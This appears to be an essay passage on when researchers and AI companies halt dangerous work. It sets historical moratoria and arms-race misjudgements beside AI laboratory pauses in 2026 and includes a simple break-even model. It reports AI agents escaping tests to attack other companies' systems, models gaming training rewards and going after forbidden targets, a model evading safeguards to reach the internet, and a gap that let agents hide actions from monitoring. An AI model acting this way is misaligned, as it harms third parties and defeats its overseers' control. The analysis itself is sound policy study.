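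She was also unsure whether the same people would have stopped a large part of their science if it had looked more dangerous. They tended to think their own experiments were safe while doubting other people's. Some believed that nobody should ever restrict research. Berg recalled that most of his committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, although nobody would put the risk at zero. So the 1974 signatories gave up a few experiments for a short time to guard against a danger they considered unlikely.

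Grace also found that, unlike people preparing for AI, the biologists were dealing with experiments their colleagues were about to do. She found little sign that they prepared for anything more than a few years away.

### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror organisms, well before anyone can make one. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria all work by fitting the shapes of particular molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape all of them and spread unchecked.

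In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that they published a 299-page technical study with the article, and that several of them had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant to study mirror cells. Her position was much like Berg's in 1971, except that she and her colleagues gave their warning before anyone had made even a crude mirror organism.

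The 2024 group wanted scientists not to create a self-reproducing mirror cell unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Unlike the 1974 moratorium, this one had no date for a decision. The group did not object to mirror molecules themselves, which may be useful in longer-lasting drugs.

In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, scientists and others met at Asilomar for a summit on the future of biotechnology. The subjects included biological weapons, which Baltimore had excluded in 1975, and mirror life.

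The May 2026 Mint opinion article *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* describes the mirror-life moratorium as holding and gives five reasons. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had arrived, the community was small, no state had staked its position on getting there first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. The article suggests that the effort needed all five. A short pause probably does not, since biologists in 1974 disagreed sharply about the danger and still complied, but an indefinite halt may well need more than a short pause does.

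The moratorium has also been easy to keep so far. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the creation of mirror life ten to thirty years away, so a scientist who keeps the promise today gives up a research programme but not an organism they could soon make. Scientists also have to decide how far work on mirror molecules can go before it becomes work on a mirror cell. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that nearly everyone agrees with its title, a quotation from the synthetic biologist John Glass, but that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect.

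By the autumn of 2026 the effort had spread beyond the scientists who began it. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had warned that the consequences could be catastrophic, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem. British government advisers were less certain, noting that a mirror bacterium might also be less able to infect ordinary cells. Campaigners want governments to refuse funding for mirror organisms and to screen orders for the unusual ingredients needed to make them. These are still mostly proposals, and for now the halt depends, as the one in 1974 did, on the people able to do the work choosing not to.

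### The 2023 letter on AI

AI researchers first borrowed the conference's name and later tried to copy its method. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, held a meeting at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter that quoted one of them. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

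More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter and did not present this as compliance. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

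The 2023 signatories asked for a pause about as long as the time between the biologists' letter and their conference. But Berg and his colleagues promised to hold back their own experiments, whereas most of the 2023 signatories had no frontier model to stop training. The biologists also named particular experiments and left the rest of their field open. A laboratory that stopped training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have given up its next product, with no assurance that its competitors would do the same.

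## How belief about a rival decides whether to stop

In 2023, an AI laboratory considering a pause had to guess how likely its competitors were to overtake it and how much that would matter. American officials made the same guesses about the Soviet Union in 1949 and 1969. Writing the choice as a calculation shows how much the decision depends on these guesses.

### The break-even point

Suppose a group is building a dangerous system and can either carry on at full speed or slow down. Its own system has a chance *a* of causing a catastrophe if the group carries on and a smaller chance *b* if it slows down. *L* is the loss from that catastrophe. Slowing down also raises the chance that the rival gets there first, by an amount *g*, and *R* is the loss if the rival does. Slowing is worth it when

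(a − b)L > gR

The left side is what the group gains in safety, and the right side is competitive pressure.

In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% at full speed and 5% after a slowdown, and slowing adds 30 percentage points to the rival's chance of winning. Slowing then reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.15L and increases the expected loss from a rival's victory by 0.30R. The two are equal when R = 0.5L, so a group with these estimates should slow down if it thinks a rival's victory would be less than half as bad as the catastrophe.

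Two committee members could agree on all three probabilities and still vote differently because one thinks living under a rival's AI would be nearly as bad as extinction and the other does not. Such a disagreement could account for the two votes that separate the endings of *AI 2027*. The two sides in 1949 had a similar disagreement. The General Advisory Committee thought R was small because atomic bombs would still deter an attack, while the Joint Chiefs called a Soviet monopoly on the Super intolerable.

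If the rival slows down too, g shrinks. If g were 5 percentage points instead of 30, carrying on would make sense only if R were more than three times L. If g falls to zero, any reduction in danger justifies slowing, however much the group fears its rival.

The rival's system may also be as dangerous as the group's own. R then has two parts, the loss if the rival's system causes a catastrophe and the loss if it works, *W*. If the rival's system also has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, R = 0.2L + 0.8W, and the break-even point is W = 0.375L. The group should therefore carry on in some cases where it would have slowed down for a rival with a safe system, because letting this rival win might cause the same catastrophe.

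The answer reverses if the technology is much more dangerous for everyone. Suppose both sides face a 60% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and slowing still cuts the group's own risk by three-quarters, to 15%. The group should then slow down unless W is more than 2.25 times L, because beating the rival is worth little if winning would probably end in disaster. A rival that understood this would also have reason to slow down, which would reduce g.

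### A model in which every team reacts

The calculation above treats the rival's speed as fixed, but rivals respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

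Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. In the notation above, e is W/L.

Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so skill usually decides the race when µ is large, and recklessness usually decides it when µ is small.

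Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning goes up by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s times e. But the team also takes on extra risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the extra risk balance at s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

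With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win as the number of teams grows. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

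Knowledge increases the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take fewer precautions. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by e, so it takes full precautions only if its lead is at least e. Less hostile teams are sometimes safer when all skill is public than when each team knows only its own. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, for example, the chance of disaster is 42% when skill is public and 56% when it is private.

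In this model, whatever the teams know is true. A real team might be far ahead but wrongly believe that its rival is close, as the United States did at least twice, and so take unnecessary risks. Correcting that mistake would make the race safer, even though knowledge generally adds danger in the model.

### The race with Germany

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if German scientists knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs the following year. He had seen no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues, which was reasonable, and that their government would back them, which turned out to be wrong. By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed.

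The Allies took another two years to establish this. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) finds it surprising that Britain and the United States apparently spied so little on the German programme, when fear of it was a key motive for their own and they tried so hard to sabotage its supply of heavy water. The British had better sources than the Americans, and by the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German work was going nowhere, partly because they saw no sign of the large factories a bomb would need.

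General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, answered in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to search for German nuclear work, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Even then Groves waited for the remaining scientists and laboratories to be captured.

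His caution is defensible if R is large enough. A German atomic bomb in 1944 could have changed the outcome of the war, so even a very small g would have been a good reason to continue. But on that reasoning, hardly any evidence short of Germany's defeat could have justified stopping.

Germany's defeat did not stop the project either. According to Ord's figures, employment peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, and about half of the project's total spending came that year. That same month, when the likely target was already Japan, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States had been in a serious race with Germany early in the effort.

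Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave the laboratory because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home and sailed on Christmas Eve. The laboratory's head of intelligence forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

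Rotblat also asked why others who had joined because of Germany stayed on. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. The project had started because of a rival, but people now had other reasons to continue it, so removing the rival as a reason changed very little.

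The project also helped a different rival, the Soviet Union. Soviet spies collected thousands of pages about it, and Ord reports a common estimate that their work brought the first Soviet bomb forward by one to two years.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. American intelligence agencies soon judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the start of the "missile gap" controversy to that judgement. Over the next four years many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

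The table compares estimates of how many Soviet launchers could fire at the United States. The earlier figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum. The later figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate the agencies prepared together.

| Who made the estimate, and when | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
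|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

In April 1960 an intelligence working group reported that it could find only one operational Soviet site, the test range at Tyuratam. Yet the official estimate of June 1961 was still 50 to 100 launchers, according to a later State Department document. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA by Bird and Bird, credits spy planes and the new Corona satellites with finally providing solid evidence.

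Even the September 1961 estimate may have been too high. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the agencies had found four Soviet missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The official range was higher because it allowed for sites nobody had yet detected, but the United States was ahead by either count.

The Soviet missile worked but was cumbersome. The agencies concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. American analysts had seen what the Soviet Union could build and assumed it would, much as Compton had assumed about Germany. They had been roughly right about a different threat, the 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could hit Europe.

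The better Soviet missiles came later. According to State Department records, the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers in October 1963, which fits the revised forecast for that summer. Anyone with the right photographs could have had two years of warning. By then, as Bird and Bird describe, alarm over the Soviet successes of 1957 had led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

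The Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs, gave the highest figure both times. Its analysts may have been honest, since they had little evidence and good reason to fear an underestimate. But a President who relied on its estimate of the threat would have been trusting the service with the most to gain from a high one.

### Checking whether there is a race

The researcher Haydn Belfield warns, based on these two cases, that anyone joining a race should first make sure there is one. He argues that both American crash programmes rested on a mistake about the rival and mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. He worries that people who care about AI safety will one day back a national crash programme because they think a reckless opponent is about to win.

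Belfield considers the 1939 scientists' decision defensible given what they knew, but is more critical of continuing after the German threat had gone. For AI, he suggests watching whether a rival's leading researchers stop publishing, where its computing power goes and how much its government spends. He also warns that secrecy keeps mistakes from being corrected. Rotblat could not explain himself to his colleagues, and the government classified its 1961 correction of the missile gap estimate so highly that few people who had believed in the gap could read it.

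*Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, by Belfield and a colleague in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, uses political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that poorly matches the dangers a state faces.

But governments underestimate rivals too, as American officials did with the first Soviet atomic bomb and later with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Belfield mentions the mistake about the bomb. When a reader objected that he had not shown a general pattern of false races, he agreed. He had meant the two stories as a reminder to check. His suggestion that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade is also hard to test, because nobody knows what governments would have done after the war without the project.

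Errors this large can easily change the decision. The CIA's forecast for 1961 was at least six times too high. If the group in the illustrative example had overestimated g by the same factor, the true value would be 0.05, and it should slow down even if a rival's victory would be twice as bad as the catastrophe. If its estimate had been half the true value, g would be 0.60, and it should slow down only if a rival's victory would be less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* at least has a specific figure for its lead, two months, while Groves and Truman had none.

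A group that cannot trust its estimate of g can still work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. Nixon's advisers did not need to do this, because they thought biological weapons added so little that no plausible Soviet lead would matter. When R is large, though, better intelligence about the rival may be more useful than further argument about whether to stop.

### The order postponed in May 2026

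On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI he had planned to sign that day. The order would have let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the text after Anthropic, an AI company, developed Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary testing.

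Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order. "We're leading China," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a last-minute campaign by David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March. Sacks phoned Trump that Thursday, although he had reportedly told officials earlier in the week that he would not oppose the scheme. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced AI, made similar calls. According to press reports that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. He also believes regulation could make the United States fall behind China.

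Trump gave no figure for the American lead in the remarks Kahn quotes, and Kahn reports none from Sacks, Musk or Zuckerberg. Yet the decision depended on the size of that lead. If China was a year behind, waiting 90 days before release would have carried little risk of losing first place. If it was a month behind, the risk would have been greater, although companies could have kept training their next models while the agencies tested the finished ones. A compulsory scheme that delayed every release might have reduced the lead more, which was Sacks's stronger point.

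A lead is normally a reason to think that g is small and that the country can accept some delay. Trump treated the lead as something to protect from any delay, as OpenBrain's leaders do in *AI 2027* when they ask why they should stop while they are winning.

Anthropic's closest known competitor was another American company, OpenAI. Tests by OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. If both companies had waited for the same tests, neither would have lost much ground to the other. But the scheme was voluntary, so Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies could have stayed out and released their models without waiting.

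## Restraint by a company's leadership: AI laboratories, 2023–2026

The leaders of an AI company can stop their own work without a President's order or their competitors' agreement. Between 2023 and late 2026, leaders did this several times while other companies carried on, which makes these stops the closest real cases to the vote in *AI 2027*. But people without a vote can still undo such a decision, as happened to OpenAI's board in 2023.

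### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

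The directors said they had removed Altman because he was not "consistently candid" with them, and did not accuse him of moving too fast. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed interim chief executive that weekend, denied that they had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. The vote was therefore not a decision by a few people to slow AI development, but it does test whether a small board can make an unpopular decision last.

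The OpenAI board's removal of Altman lasted less than five days. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the board's decision. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

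The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman because a non-profit controlled OpenAI and its board answered to a mission rather than to shareholders. But the staff could leave, and Microsoft had the money and computers for them to continue their work there. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the directors gave them little reason to give up that sale. A board that stopped a project and showed its staff evidence of danger might get more support. In *AI 2027*, employees' protests likewise make the White House drop its plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive.

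### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also commit to restraint before a crisis. In 2023 Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

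In the break-even calculation, the old promise to stop did not depend on *g*, the extra chance that a rival gets there first. The new policy requires the company to stop only if *g* is small. This is coherent, but it no longer commits the company to stopping in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If every laboratory adopted the same rule, at most one of them would ever have to stop.

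The policy was a poor guide to what Anthropic did. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in February the company discarded three days of training on the model Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. The freeze lasted about a month, and staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams paused most new features.

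Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the training measures, because a model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. It would have had less commercial reason to stop work on a model that was dangerous but performed well.

### OpenAI's August pause

Two events led OpenAI to slow down in the summer of 2026. In July, its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance.

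OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, lists what the company stopped. Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI suspended research in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let each type of work resume once it had passed a check. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

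OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the public learned of it only afterwards. The largest run stayed on hold for at least another ten days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted on 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, but it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

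OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as safe and when to start again. Its evidence included a test modelled on the July attack. In that test, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test and had a product release that depended on it. The government's part was small. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra.

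OpenAI also introduced a rule that lets staff stop work without waiting for executives to meet. When its monitoring software raises a top-priority alarm, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Such a pause does not require a vote, though it is much smaller than the stop the Oversight Committee considers.

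### Anthropic's August pauses

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in a separate test.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cybersecurity tests. For several weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on the simulated tasks it considered riskier. By 31 August both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks stayed paused until staff could review them by hand.

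Pausing a security test stops the model from doing damage during the test, but it does not slow the model's development, and the company learns less about the model's abilities while the pause lasts. Only the training pause resembles the choice in the scenarios, and it covered only part of the training.

The timing also shows how little outsiders could tell from the companies' statements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Yet Anthropic's training pause lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by 31 August, so it had probably already begun when Anthropic was saying this. OpenAI's leaders therefore had reason to believe that their main competitor was working at full speed when it probably was not.

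### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped work again on 20 September, after a research model got past its safeguards and gained limited access to the internet. This time the company halted the training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found.

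The September incident came just over three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under stricter security. The August pause had lasted long enough for the company to meet its own requirements, but not to prevent another failure. OpenBrain needs its pause to find out whether a model has the wrong goals, which is a much larger task than making research computers secure.

Outsiders can only partly check whether the second round of repairs was better. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents exclude hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards,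 but they had not verified this. OpenAI disclosed only on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, so a competitor that slowed down in response to the pause might have kept waiting after OpenAI restarted.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

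The decision shows that a company's researchers can get its leaders to act on a concern, even when a product is nearly ready. But withholding a finished model from customers reduces a company's sales, not its technical progress, because its staff can still study the model and, unless the company forbids it, use it to help build the next one. In *AI 2027*, the danger comes from this internal use.

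### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

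Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is the stop most like the choice in the scenarios. It delays a more capable system, rather than a test or a product launch, and the people who ordered it knew that rivals were close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. If Anthropic's nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half its lead.

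Anthropic is also using the delay to reassign staff. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of the teams that make models more capable. These transfers could slow Anthropic for longer than the delay does. But Amodei presents all the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, and the company could also decide not to repeat it.

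Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research that makes later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. In the same essay, Amodei proposes a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

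Anthropic's own wait is between about a sixth and a quarter of the one Amodei wants for everybody. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, so competition may not explain the whole difference. Still, the gap gives a rough idea of how much competition matters, because the danger from a new model is the same whether or not other companies wait, while Anthropic loses more if it waits alone.

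### Attempts at a joint slowdown

By the end of August 2026, many employees of AI companies, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's request that governments support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter asked for less than the 2023 open letter, which sought an immediate pause, but many of its signatories worked at the companies that would have to slow down.

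Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6–12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet.

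He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about how dangerous ones behave. Now they had plenty to study, and an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that others could check whether they were keeping their promises.
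- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said some forms of coordination under the second would be legally difficult without government support. This is probably partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The biologists who agreed to put off experiments in 1974 did not face this problem.

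The replies were friendlier than those of 2023. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and supported access for independent evaluators. Elon Musk also responded favourably. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of its own model. He was in effect arguing that each company can decide for itself when to wait. That is true of a single product launch, but it does not address companies' fear of falling behind their competitors.

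Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is pushing companies towards bad outcomes but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The objection applies more to a joint slowdown than to a company stopping alone. If everyone slows equally, the leader stays in front, but a leader that stops alone may be overtaken.

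President Trump showed no interest in imposing a slowdown. In late September he said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies are to supervise themselves (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It does not call for a slowdown, though it might make a later one easier to verify.

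Amodei's first step has also run into difficulty. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes what the companies have allowed so far but says that evaluators are not getting the full access an employee would have, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Competitors will find it harder to rely on each other's promises if evaluators can see only part of what goes on.

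By November neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was asking for a complete stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold.

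OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own progress on it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. Publishing perplexity would not fix this, because competitors would learn how capable OpenAI's models are but not how carefully the company handles them. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, knowing more about competitors' capabilities can increase the danger. Publishing perplexity would be more useful as part of an agreement that set the limits.

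### Whether stopping cost a company its position

Both companies acknowledge that slowing down is costly. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and in November of a "real competitive cost", but gave no figure for either. A company that wants credit for its restraint, or wants the law to restrain its competitors, has a reason to emphasise what it has given up.

There is no clear sign yet that either company lost its place near the front because of a pause. Two weeks after announcing its August slowdown, OpenAI judged Astra ready for release. Karpf thought in mid-September that Anthropic was beating OpenAI, but Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer, so the pauses do not explain the difference well. On 19 November, after Anthropic had disclosed its incidents and its August pauses, investors bought $81 billion of its shares in the largest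 stock market debut on record.

That sale is weaker evidence about the longer delay, which Anthropic announced eleven days later. The share price had fallen below its initial level the week before the announcement, so the announcement cannot have caused that fall.

The earlier pauses were also too short to test the fear of being overtaken. OpenAI stopped for two weeks and then for 11 days, while leading AI companies are often a few months apart. In August, Anthropic was pausing part of its training at about the same time as OpenAI, so each company had less to lose to the other, even though they had no agreement. Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test, especially if competitors keep training. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. At that rate, a six-week delay loses nearly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have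 without that help.

The companies known to have stopped training were also leading the field or close to it. Perhaps only a leader can risk stopping, which would fit Anthropic's February policy. But leaders also have the most capable models, so they are likely to encounter serious dangers first. The 2026 stops fit both explanations. If a company in third or fourth place paused over a similar danger, that would help distinguish between them.

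Most of the known stops followed incidents that had become public or soon would, but this may partly reflect what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic did not disclose its February and April measures until August. Google reported in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Other laboratories may have stopped work without telling anyone, or continued after similar incidents.

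## The AI 2027 committee beside real decision bodies

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* can order OpenBrain to stop using its best model. Neither the physicists of 1939 nor the General Advisory Committee had that power over the work that worried them.

| Body | Size | Members' interests | Power to bind | Distance of the rival | Time to decide | What it stopped | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
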